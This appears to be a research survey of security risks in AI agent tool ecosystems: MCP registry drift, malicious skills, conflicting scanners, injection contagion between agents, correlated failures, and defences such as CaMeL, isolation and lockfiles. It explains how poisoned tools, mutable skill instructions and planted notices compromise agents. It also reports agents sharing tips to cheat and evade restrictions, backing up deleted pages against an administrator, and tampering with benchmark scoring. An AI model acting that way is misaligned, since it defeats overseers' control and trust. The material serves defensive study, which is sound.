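A tool that was safe when its user approved it may not stay safe. Kraishan measured how often servers change by comparing successive versions in the official registry, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. 8,900 of the servers had more than one version.

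| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in description, packages or remote addresses | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | about 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

A silent change keeps the same identifiers but alters what they mean or where they lead. Most of these changes were new wording in a server's description, so the 40.6% includes many harmless edits. A move to a different host is more serious because it sends an agent's requests to another machine under the same registry name. Kraishan believes most of the 370 moves were routine migrations. The registry's records don't distinguish a migration from a takeover, and MCP doesn't notify users who have already installed the server.

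The 4.2% also understates how common such moves are among remote servers, because only 35.9% of version records list a remote address, and a server without one can't be redirected.

None of the 72,606 records includes the server's tool definitions (the names, descriptions and input formats that the model reads). A developer can therefore rewrite a tool's description, the change that matters most for tool poisoning, without leaving any trace in the registry. Kraishan's figures count changes to servers' registry listings, so they miss changes to tool definitions.

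Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious weakness, such as accepting connections without a login. This may be because developers who often rewrite their listings are less careful in general, since the changes themselves probably don't cause the weaknesses.

Skills can change in a similar way. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which a security company published a harmless-looking skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web page. After the skill passed the marketplaces' checks, the company changed the page. A second scan of the skill's file would have found nothing new.

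Attackers have also used delayed changes. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs, a security research group, found copies of existing skills to which attackers had later added credential-stealing code. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though some may have come before attackers added the code.

### Popular skills and conflicting scanners

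If reviewers can't examine every tool, they could start with the most popular ones. Xiong and Zhang studied how attention is distributed on ClawHub, which grew from 33,399 skills in March 2026 to 65,175 in June. Reviewing the top 1% of skills, about 650, would cover 21.36% of downloads, but the top 10% would cover only 46.93%.

Users do little reviewing themselves. No stars or comments had been left on 77.86% of skills, and most of those skills had text suggesting they could do something sensitive, such as run commands or use the network.

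Popularity is also a poor sign of safety. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) warns that people can inflate download counts, and reports that many malicious skills had significant counts before their removal. In the official MCP registry, Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses in its code, though the most popular tenth of servers had a lower rate of serious findings (7.5%, compared with 11.1% overall).

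That leaves automated scanning, which ClawHub runs after a skill is published, according to *SkillProbe* (2026). Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners whose results ClawHub displays. One uses a language model, one applies fixed rules to the skill's contents, and the third, VirusTotal, combines results from many security products.

All three scanners gave a usable verdict on 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. They therefore disagreed on 23,702 skills, or 38% of the total.

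To find out which scanners were right, two researchers independently judged whether each of 180 skills needed human review, without seeing the scanners' results, and then resolved their disagreements. Whether a skill needs review is a broader question than whether it is malicious.

| Scanner | Share of skills needing review that it flagged | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% |
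| Fixed rules | 21.67% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% |

Using all three scanners would still miss many problems. The researchers judged that 24.16% of the skills no scanner had flagged needed review. These percentages come from a pool of 276 skills whose exact contents the researchers could recover, so rates for the whole registry may differ.

Most flags meant only "suspicious", so the 23,702 flagged skills on ClawHub shouldn't all be counted as malicious. But because the scanners disagree, a clean result from one of them is weak evidence of safety. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* describes a malicious copy of a popular skill that was still listed on skills.sh after passing three scans.

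### Agents that find and install their own tools

MCP and ClawHub let agents discover and select tools according to the task, as *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains, so a person doesn't have to choose each one. An agent asked to convert an unfamiliar file might search a registry, install a skill and use it within the same request. The skill may contain instructions to get another one.

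The agent's dependency graph can therefore grow without anyone deciding to add to it. Two people who start with identical agents may have different tools a week later, and neither may know what their agent has added. A list of tools made at installation would soon be out of date.

Agents can also write their own skills, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, explains that OpenClaw encourages this. Both these skills and those from the community can run with full access to the system. Writing its own skills makes an agent somewhat less dependent on strangers, but hidden instructions in something it has read could influence what it writes.

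Even searching a catalogue exposes an agent to manipulation, because it reads descriptions that strangers wrote to get their tools chosen. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes tests on 327 skills in which fake signs of popularity could sway an agent's choice. Such signs can fool people too, but an attacker who finds wording that works on one agent may be able to reuse it on every agent with the same model.

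Installing a skill also has effects beyond the current task. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that a skill can come with a list of tools it may use without asking. In at least one major agent, this list turns off the confirmation prompts for those tools. If the agent installed the skill itself, the user may never have approved either the skill or its actions.

Installing skills more often could increase exposure. Jia and colleagues found that names of known malicious skills affected about one public skill in 7,400. By a rough calculation, someone who installed ten randomly chosen skills a year would have about a 0.1% chance of getting at least one of these, compared with about 3.3% for an agent that installed one every working day, or 250 a year. Agents don't choose at random, and attackers promote their skills, so the actual risk could be much higher or lower. There seem to be no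 public figures on how often agents install tools without a person's approval.

### Where concentration creates a single point of failure

Downloads are unevenly spread on ClawHub, but no single skill dominates. The Gini coefficient for downloads is 0.528, well below the 0.925 that Jia and colleagues found for dependencies among skills. The registry has 62 million downloads in total, and the 650 or so skills in the top 1% average about 20,000 each. An attacker who took over one of these skills could harm many people but would not affect most of the registry's users, unless other popular skills depended on it.

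Names and listings are more scattered. The projects Tang and colleagues found had an average of about three listings each across the 17 marketplaces. If one marketplace went offline, users could find most projects elsewhere. But a malicious project is harder to remove, because several operators may have to delete it. The official registry is a partial exception, because other catalogues copy its records and could copy a false one within an hour.

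Code hosting is far more concentrated: nearly all the links Li and Gao examined led to GitHub. A break-in at GitHub could therefore affect almost every listed server. The failures Li and Gao found were smaller, because each abandoned account name or leaked token gave access to only one developer's projects.

Hosting also looks highly concentrated at first. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 remote servers and reached 76, of which 65 (85.5%) were on Cloudflare's network. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each network's share, was 0.736. It would be 1 if a single network had every server, and economists commonly treat anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated.

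Much of that comes from how Sohail chose the sample. Smithery supplied 56 of the 76 servers, all under one domain that is almost certainly on Cloudflare's network. Without them, Cloudflare has nine of 20 servers, or 45%, and the index falls to 0.275. Twenty servers are too few for a reliable estimate. Sohail's date for the measurements, June 2025, is also doubtful because the official registry had not yet opened.

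Cloudflare often relays traffic to machines that other companies run, so its share shows whose network answers a request, not who controls the server. An outage at Cloudflare could cut agents off from many tools at once. A compromise of its systems could be worse, but a stolen password for one server would not give an attacker access to the others. Smithery, by contrast, was a single point of failure in the strict sense, because one exposed credential allowed someone to run code on thousands of servers.

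Shared hosting can also improve security. Among the servers Sohail reached, 53 of the 56 on Smithery required a login, compared with 10 of the 20 others, probably because Smithery makes it the default. But a login also keeps outside researchers from reading the tool descriptions. Sohail could scan only seven servers for tool poisoning, none of them on Smithery, and found no problems.

Alternative tools help with outages but much less with attacks. Tang and colleagues found that 98.5% of MCP tools had at least one other tool that did the same job, including 18 for sending email through Gmail. An agent can switch to an alternative when its usual tool stops responding. But if an attacker takes over the usual tool and keeps it working, the agent and its user may see no reason to switch.

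## Spread between agents, and failure of many agents at once

Many agents can fail around the same time through contagion or a common shock. In contagion, one compromised agent passes instructions to others, which pass them on. In a common shock, one fault affects many agents because they share a component, such as a model, a library or a hosting service.

Suppose a company has one agent for email and another for purchasing that share a notes file. If the email agent obeys a hidden instruction and copies it into the notes, the purchasing agent may read and obey it too. Giving each agent its own notes would stop this contagion. Now suppose the two agents share no files but run on the same model, and both visit a web page containing an instruction that this model tends to follow. Both may obey it, and separating them would not help because each reads the instruction directly from the page.

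### When contagion dies out

Epidemiologists use a simple model for diseases that spread through a network of contacts, and it can be applied to agents. Let β be the chance that a compromised agent passes its instructions to one particular reader in a given round of messages. Let δ be the chance that a compromised agent recovers in that round, for example because the host clears its context. Spread dies out if

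β ÷ δ < 1 ÷ λ

Here λ is the network's largest eigenvalue, which measures how quickly the routes through the network multiply with each step. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (Caravelli, 2025) lists this rule under epidemic spreading as the "spectral threshold condition".

- **Complete network:** every agent reads the other four. Each step multiplies the routes by four, so λ is 4 and the threshold is 0.25.
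- **Two-way star:** a hub exchanges messages with four agents that don't contact each other. The hub reaches four agents, but each of them reaches only the hub. Two steps multiply the routes by four, which is a factor of two per step, so λ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5.
- **One-way chain:** each agent sends messages only to the next. After four steps there is nowhere left to go, so λ is 0 and spread cannot sustain itself, however high β is.

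If β is 10% and δ is 30%, the ratio β/δ is 0.33. While few agents are compromised, their expected number eventually changes by a factor of 1 − δ + βλ per round, so it grows by 10% per round in the complete network and shrinks by 10% per round in the star.

The threshold also falls as the network grows.

| Agents | Threshold in a complete network | Threshold in a two-way star |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
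| 17 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Connecting more agents can therefore allow contagion even if each agent resists injection as well as before. The effect is probably smaller than the table shows, because an agent that exchanges messages with a hundred others may give each message less attention.

Any network without loops has an eigenvalue of zero, like the chain. This includes a network where one agent sends messages to thousands of others and never reads their replies, even though an injection in that agent could reach them all in one step. The threshold shows whether spread can keep going, not how many agents it reaches. Package dependencies also run mostly in one direction, but the npm worm spread back through people who both installed and published packages.

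### What the model leaves out

The formula uses one β for every link and one δ for every agent, and both stay constant. Real agents differ, especially in how quickly they recover. An agent that starts each task with an empty context recovers quickly, but one that has saved the hostile instruction to its long-term memory may not recover until somebody finds it there. When δ is close to zero, almost any loop can sustain the spread.

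The model also treats each attempt as independent, but an instruction that is spreading has already worked at least once. If the next agent runs the same language model, the instruction is more likely to work again than the average attack success rate implies. In Gray Swan's tests, 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded. At that rate, the spread would continue only if each compromised agent reached about a thousand others before it recovered. If an instruction worked on half the agents that read it, reaching two would be enough. A few such instructions could exist even when the average is 0.1%.

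Other omissions make the danger look greater than it is. Models often paraphrase what they read, so an instruction may lose its effect as agents pass it along. An agent may also obey an instruction without passing it on, and contagion requires both.

Contagion below the threshold can still do harm, because an attacker can start with many agents. If each compromised agent passes the instruction to an average of 0.5 others, 100 initial victims lead to a total of about 200 compromised agents (100 + 50 + 25 and so on). With an average of 0.9, the total is about 1,000.

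### Measurements in small groups

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted a model of this kind to groups of five agents. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted another as reached when its output contained the exact codeword. They ran 20 five-round tests per network.

| Network | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Agents reached by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
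| Two-way star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |

The complete network and the star were far above their thresholds. Spread cannot sustain itself in the chain, but the codeword still reached 92% of agents there because nearly every agent passed it on and almost none dropped it. For a small group doing one short task, the threshold is a poor predictor of how many agents an instruction will reach.

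The fitted β was much lower in the complete network than in the chain, perhaps because an agent that reads four messages repeats less of each. If so, a β measured in one network may not hold in another. The close fit is weak support for the model because each curve had two adjustable parameters and only four data points. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to records of simulated attacks, the typical error was about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 for the codewords. They describe the threshold as a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

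In another experiment, they planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's standing instructions. They tested groups of three or four agents built with six popular frameworks (kits for making agents work together). In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in groups that included a reviewer. In the sixth, 89% of agents did. An agent is more likely to accept a notice planted this way than an instruction hidden on a web page, because agents normally treat their standing instructions as authoritative.

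False claims in ordinary messages rarely affected the group's final result when stated plainly. Claims made to look credible affected it in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% of runs in the sixth, CrewAI.

The spread also depended on where the planted notice started. In two frameworks with a supervising agent, a notice that started with the supervisor reached every agent. When it started with a worker, the rate was 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. A supervisor that reads outside text is therefore a much greater risk to the group than a worker that does.

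Xie and colleagues also tested a program that checks messages between agents. In one star-shaped group, its fastest setting cut β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the final share of affected agents from 80% to 18%. The fitted values were still above the threshold, so according to the model the program only slowed the spread, and the task ended before the claim got much further.

### Hubs in large populations

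Hubs are also a weak point in much larger groups. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents playing a game in which pairs choose between two words and try to match. The agents remembered their last five rounds and chose words with probabilities taken from four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

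The researchers took populations of 10,000 agents that had settled on one word and replaced some of them with agents that always chose the alternative. They then looked for the smallest share of replacements that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs.

| Position of the stubborn agents | Median share needed, very uneven network | Median share needed, more even network |
|---|---|---|
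| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

In the very uneven network, an attacker who controlled the hubs would need about a sixth as many agents as one who controlled random agents. The number of stubborn agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely by model and word pair. With Llama, between one and 32 out of 10,000 were enough for some conventions. At the other extreme, a few conventions changed only when every agent was stubborn.

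Adding connections often made a preferred word harder to overturn, the opposite of what the epidemic model predicts. With Phi-4, overturning the preferred word took 29% of agents when all agents could interact with each other, but only 13% when each had four partners. This is probably because one stubborn neighbour has more influence on an agent with four partners than on one with thousands. Llama's preferred words were easier to overturn with more connections.

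Whether dense connections help an attacker depends partly on how agents come to accept what other agents tell them. An agent may obey a hidden instruction after reading it once, which resembles the epidemic model, but a false belief that needs repeated confirmation spreads more like the word game. Passaro and colleagues distinguish their attack from prompt injection because the stubborn agents send only ordinary messages.

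### Spread in tests and outside them

In 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, a self-replicating prompt, on email assistants in a simplified test. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later showed spread across up to five steps in an isolated test ecosystem. The overall success rate was 63%, but sandbox isolation stopped the spread completely. Some attacks that work on single agents fail against groups. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that two attacks that succeeded in 37% to 77% of single-agent tests had a 0.0% success rate on three multi-agent systems. The paper's own attack on such systems had success rates of 40% to 78%.

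OpenAI has found the same weakness in its own models. On 25 September 2026, it disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated system for finding attacks, had discovered self-replicating prompt injections in simulated environments. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company saw no effects beyond simulated tool calls. According to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, OpenAI made the discovery in June and knew of no real incident involving such an attack. OpenAI now includes self-replication among the attacks it uses to train future models.

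*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), an insurance report from July 2026, similarly describes self-spreading injections as proofs of concept that had not caused a major loss. According to *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026), an Anthropic report in October identified AI worms as a new cyber threat. The July and September statements cover only what their authors knew at the time. Trout and colleagues also point out that nobody systematically tracks which agents interact with one another, so an outbreak could go unnoticed.

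There is firmer evidence that agents influence one another in practice without an outside attacker. *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, recounts a Reuters investigation into OpenAI agents that used a German-language programmers' wiki as a message board. Researchers found more than 15,000 edits, including advice on cheating at tasks and getting around OpenAI's restrictions. When an administrator began deleting the pages, the agents made backup copies and left directions for finding them.

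In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Passaro and colleagues recount that the agents worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring, which led to a successful cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

These two cases weren't prompt injection, because no outsider planted the instructions. But the wiki accepted edits from the public, so an attacker could have left text for the same agents to read. The figure of 15,000 edits is a count of messages rather than of agents that acted on them.

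People can also contribute to the spread. In early 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing Chat to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. According to Trout and colleagues, the chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web in separate conversations, which apparently made the persona easier to bring out again.

### The same average loss, with a different worst case

A common shock can make many agents fail at once, even if they have no contact with each other. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average, ten will fail each year however the failures are related, but the worst case depends on what the agents share.

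| How the agents fail | Average loss | Chance of losing at least 300 | Chance of losing all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | practically zero | practically zero |
| In three equal groups, each sharing a provider | 10 | 3% | one in a million |
| All together | 10 | 1% | 1% |

If the agents fail independently, the company will lose between three and 20 of them in more than 99% of years. If they all share one component, the company will lose none in 99 years out of 100, and could easily mistake a long run without failures for evidence that its agents are safe.

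Dividing the agents among three providers makes losing all of them at once very unlikely, provided that the providers fail independently. But it triples the chance that some provider will fail and the company will lose a third of its agents. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the company can manage with the remaining two-thirds.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), uses the term "monoculture collapse" for agents failing together because they share a model. In one hypothetical example, a bank uses five fraud-detection agents built on the same model. A new type of fraud exploits a blind spot in that model, so all five miss it. Because the agents agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate. Five agents on one model can therefore provide much less protection than five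 independent checks.

### Why insurers worry about shared models

Insurers call this accumulation risk, the danger that one event will produce claims on many policies. Suppose an insurer covers the 1,000 agents for $1 million each. Its expected payout is $10 million a year in every row of the table. If failures are independent, $20 million will cover the claims in more than 99% of years. If all the agents fail together, the insurer needs $1 billion for the year they fail. Holding that much money is expensive, so premiums must rise even though the average loss stays the same.

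Trout and colleagues identify several places where such losses could accumulate. Three model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for more than 80% of deployments. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing services behind agents. They also list widely used applications, MCP, and injections that work on many models. An agent can depend on several of these at once, so the shares can't be added together.

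Insurers currently limit their losses by excluding some events, such as large outages at model providers, and by capping payouts in the tens of millions of dollars. But Trout and colleagues also report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents came from "silent coverage", meaning older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. An insurer that carefully limits its new AI policies may still owe much more under its old ones.

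The report recommends that insurers track how many of their customers depend on the same models, cloud services and tools, and estimate the losses from rare disasters, as they already do for hurricanes. Several of its authors work in insurance and would benefit from a larger market for AI policies. That interest may affect their growth forecasts, but it doesn't change how losses add up when many customers depend on the same system.

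### Why a larger fleet doesn't dilute a shared fault

Financial-stability researchers study a similar problem in banking, where one shock can hit many institutions that looked safe individually. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies this approach to fleets of agents that share a model. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

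Nagaraj and Lee use a measure called expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst share of cases. For the 1,000 independent agents, the average loss in the worst 1% of years is about 19 agents, or 1.9% of the fleet. For 100,000 independent agents, it is about 1.1%, because good and bad luck even out in a larger fleet. If all the agents share a fault with a 1% chance, it is the whole fleet, whatever the fleet's size. Nagaraj and Lee call the loss that remains as the fleet grows a floor, because adding agents on the same model cannot lower it.

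If attacks are deliberate, the floor can rise as the fleet grows, because attackers gain more from the same effort. The 1% chance in the example would then increase with the model's popularity.

Nagaraj and Lee also model contagion and find a threshold for it. Dividing a fleet into separate segments, or varying it so that one attack doesn't work everywhere, makes contagion less likely. But segments that share a model remain exposed to the common shock. They therefore recommend limiting dependence on any one model in advance, not just monitoring agents for failures.

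The paper's strongest claim is that nothing can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. This depends on the assumption that review cannot intercept the harmful action, which is reasonable for an agent that acts within seconds and without approval, but less so for a large payment that a person has to confirm. The paper uses illustrative numbers, so it explains how a shared fault would behave but not how likely one is.

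### Whether varied models and quick fixes help

Trout and colleagues give several reasons why losses may be less correlated than one would expect from the providers' market shares. Each provider offers several families of models, which fail in different ways. Most application developers keep a backup with another provider. And providers can fix a model centrally, so a flaw need not persist for years in thousands of separate installations.

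Gray Swan's attacks succeeded far more often against some models than against others. But all of the attacks had worked on many models, so switching providers isn't a complete defence. Reid and colleagues suggest that attacks can work across models because even models from different companies often have similar designs, training methods and training data.

Backup models are most useful during an outage, when the application can detect that the first model has stopped responding. A model following a hidden instruction still responds, so nothing triggers the switch to a backup.

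Central fixes shorten failures that affect many agents at once. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it a week later. Because OpenAI controlled the model centrally, both the problem and the fix reached everyone. A quick fix limits how long agents remain vulnerable, but it can't recover data they have already sent to an attacker.

Using different models also doesn't protect agents against compromise of other components they share. A developer who wants backup models from several providers may connect to them through LiteLLM, and the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 ran on the user's machine whichever model the program used.

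## What limits the growth of exposure, and at what cost

People who run agents can limit what reaches the agents by removing connections, blocking what passes through them, freezing components at known versions, or inspecting the components and the text they deliver. All of these get harder as an agent gains tools, and each leaves work unfinished, takes up people's attention or delays repairs.

### Removing connections

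Disconnecting a tool removes a source of text or an ability, no matter how the model responds to hostile messages. Disconnecting a skill also removes everything the agent got only through that skill.

The difficulty is knowing in advance which tools a task will need. A defence called Tool Filter automates the choice by keeping only the tools that seem relevant to the user's request. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested it and nine other defences on 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub projects and daily life. The tasks took about seven steps on average, and the agent had to change its plan as it went. A checkout page might tell it to log in first, for example. These are some of the results with GPT-4o:

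| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools before the task starts | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan before reading outside text | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks departures from it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 55.0% | 27.6% |
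| ProtectAI | Looks for injections in tools' replies | 0% | 0.9% |
| PromptGuard2 | Looks for injections in tools' replies | 60.0% | 27.2% |

The agent completed five of the 60 tasks with Tool Filter and 32 without it, because the filter often removed tools the agent later needed. The filter had seemed to reduce task completion much less on the older benchmark AgentDojo, where only six of 97 tasks require a change of plan. Some of the low attack success rates also reflect agents that did very little.

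The researchers focused on older models because newer ones had probably been trained on their attack wording, so the attack success rates are a poor guide to current models. The loss of work is more likely to persist, since it comes mainly from how the defences operate.

Removing tools also has an obvious limit. An agent whose job is to answer email has to keep reading email.

### Blocking flows between servers

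Isolation leaves tools connected but stops text from one server influencing calls to another. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that software should enforce such boundaries, because a prompt can't guarantee that the model will respect them. Maloyan and Namiot measured isolation's effect in their tests of MCP servers.

| Rule for flows between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
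|---|---|---|
| No isolation | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User must approve the flow | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No flows allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Merely instructing the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation lowered the success rate to 47.2%.

Approval lowered the attack success rate by about 4.4 percentage points for each point of lost work. Moving from approval to strict separation lowered it by only 0.9 points for each further point lost, because ordinary tasks often need two servers. For example, an agent may have to read a settings file through one server before querying a database through another.

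Even strict separation doesn't stop an attack that stays within one server. For example, a mail server can deliver a hostile message and also send the reply that leaks data. Maloyan and Namiot also designed an extension to MCP that lowered the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. They attribute most of the remaining attacks to text that the agent had a legitimate reason to retrieve, and no change to the protocol can fix that.

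The figures for approval assume that users read every request carefully, but Maloyan and Namiot warn that people may click "Allow" out of habit. More servers could also mean more requests. Five servers have 20 possible one-way data paths between them and ten have 90, although the number of requests depends on the task.

### Why people approve requests by habit

In a small study of 16 people who use agents, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three read permission requests carefully, while 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. If three in 16 users reviewed requests properly and the rest approved everything, Maloyan and Namiot's rate of 31.7% would rise to about 56%, close to the rate with no isolation.

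User review can fail because requests are unclear, as well as because of fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the actions had automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For instance, a request may name a script without showing which files it will change. Some reports involved both problems.

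*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people are better protected when they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

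The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that judged every action. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

These counts imply that the group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, and that even the group that judged every action blocked only about 60%. The study had no outside attacker, who might have made the unwanted actions look more like part of the task.

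Better permission requests can help. *Options, Not Clicks* presents ConLeash, a system that lets users grant a permission with limited scope and reuses it for later calls within that scope. This reuse handled 41.9% of tool calls without a new request. But a person who judges each call separately can still miss a harmful combination. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), even reviewers with a full log can find such a combination only if they are willing to reconstruct it.

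### Separating the plan from untrusted text

CaMeL relies on software instead of the user's attention. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. A separate model reads any outside text and can fill in only the values the plan requires.

For the wedding-venue request, the plan would be to find the latest email, extract the date and create a calendar entry. An instruction hidden in the email could not add a payment, because the plan doesn't include one, but it could still supply a false date. CaMeL therefore tracks each value and checks it against a set of rules before a tool can use it.

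This design fails when the agent can't plan the steps in advance, which is why CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a separate branch for each situation it can predict, such as a cookie notice that may or may not appear. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

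With this method, agents kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest models. Hidden instructions could not add steps to the plan, but misleading content on the screen could still make the agent take the wrong branch of the plan. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data rules because a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a rule to check.

Some evidence suggests that protection can interfere much less with an agent's tasks and speed. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a guard that checks tool calls against fixed rules. On recorded AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, one version cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 0.79% without reducing the number of completed tasks, and added 0.16 milliseconds per call. But attackers can't adapt to the guard in recorded runs, and AgentDojo's predictable tasks make it easier to write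 rules that don't block useful work.

### Freezing dependencies

Pinning can keep out malicious releases, but a project can normally pin only the dependencies it names itself.

*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) measures how little pinning achieves in npm. It calculates what 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other projects that use npm would each have installed at five points over a year, then repeats the calculation with every direct dependency pinned.

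| Average per project | Actual version rules | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Links that accept new versions automatically | 432.4 | 427.8 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |

Pinning reduced the number of automatic links by only 1%. The median GitHub project in the sample named 11 dependencies and inherited another 150, and other people had written the version rules for those 150. Pinning also increased the number of vulnerable dependencies by about 27%, assuming nobody updated the pins all year. Projects whose developers updated them would do better.

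In large projects, pinning can even increase exposure. Suppose an application pins the package `text` at version 1.2, but another of its dependencies, `forms`, needs version 1.3 or later. npm installs both versions, and the older one may bring in packages that the newer one no longer needs. If the application had accepted any compatible version, one copy of `text` would have been enough. He et al. estimate that pinning starts to increase exposure at about 498 dependencies, a size that 26% of the GitHub projects had reached.

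A lockfile solves much of this problem by recording the exact version of every dependency, including transitive ones. But it protects only the finished application, because the developer of an npm package can't pass the package's lockfile on to the people who install it.

MCP servers have a similar weakness. In tests by the security company Corelight, one server pinned to an exact release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version (Zorz, 2026, *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*). The program that launched the server did not use the developers' lockfile and resolved the dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment.

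Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended setup would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at every installation or build. Someone who had pinned one of these servers could still have received a malicious package.

Corelight fully froze five servers by installing them from lockfiles and turning off update checks, and their packages stayed the same through 457 launches in two weeks. But when it froze one of the servers, 40 of the packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those 40 affected security.

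A frozen server receives a security fix only when somebody updates its lockfile. Pinned versions contributed to similar delays after Log4Shell. James Lagermann, who found the problem at Corelight, runs a nightly check on the servers he maintains and updates any vulnerable ones the next morning. That keeps the delay short once a flaw is known, but somebody has to do it for every server. The user of a remote server can't freeze it, because its operator decides what code it runs.

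### Recording what an agent contains

Skills have no standard lockfile. In March 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* proposed one based on an Agent Dependency Graph, which records each skill's dependencies, the abilities it requires, and the skills it conflicts with. An installer searches the graph for a set of versions that work together and stay within the user's limits.

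Suppose the quarterly-report skill accepts either version of a spreadsheet skill, but version 2 needs internet access, which the user's policy forbids. The installer would choose version 1. If the report skill accepted only version 2, the installer would report that no permitted combination exists. The search took about 27 milliseconds for 1,000 skills. Getting developers to declare what their skills need would be much harder, since very few do so now.

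The lockfile records each skill's chosen version and fingerprint, a short code calculated from the skill's contents. If anyone edits the skill, the fingerprint no longer matches and the installer can refuse to install the skill. A bill of materials lists the installed skills with their abilities, dependencies and known vulnerabilities. If it also covered packages, a company could use it after a compromise like the one at axios to find which agents had inherited the compromised package. Many companies had no such list when the Log4Shell vulnerability became public.

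Neither record shows that a skill is safe, because a malicious skill can have a valid fingerprint. The proposal therefore includes a scanner, which caught 250 of 270 malicious test skills, including 21 of the 24 that contained prompt injections, and raised no false alarms on 270 harmless ones. All of these skills were constructed for testing, and real ones are probably harder to classify, since existing scanners often give conflicting results on them.

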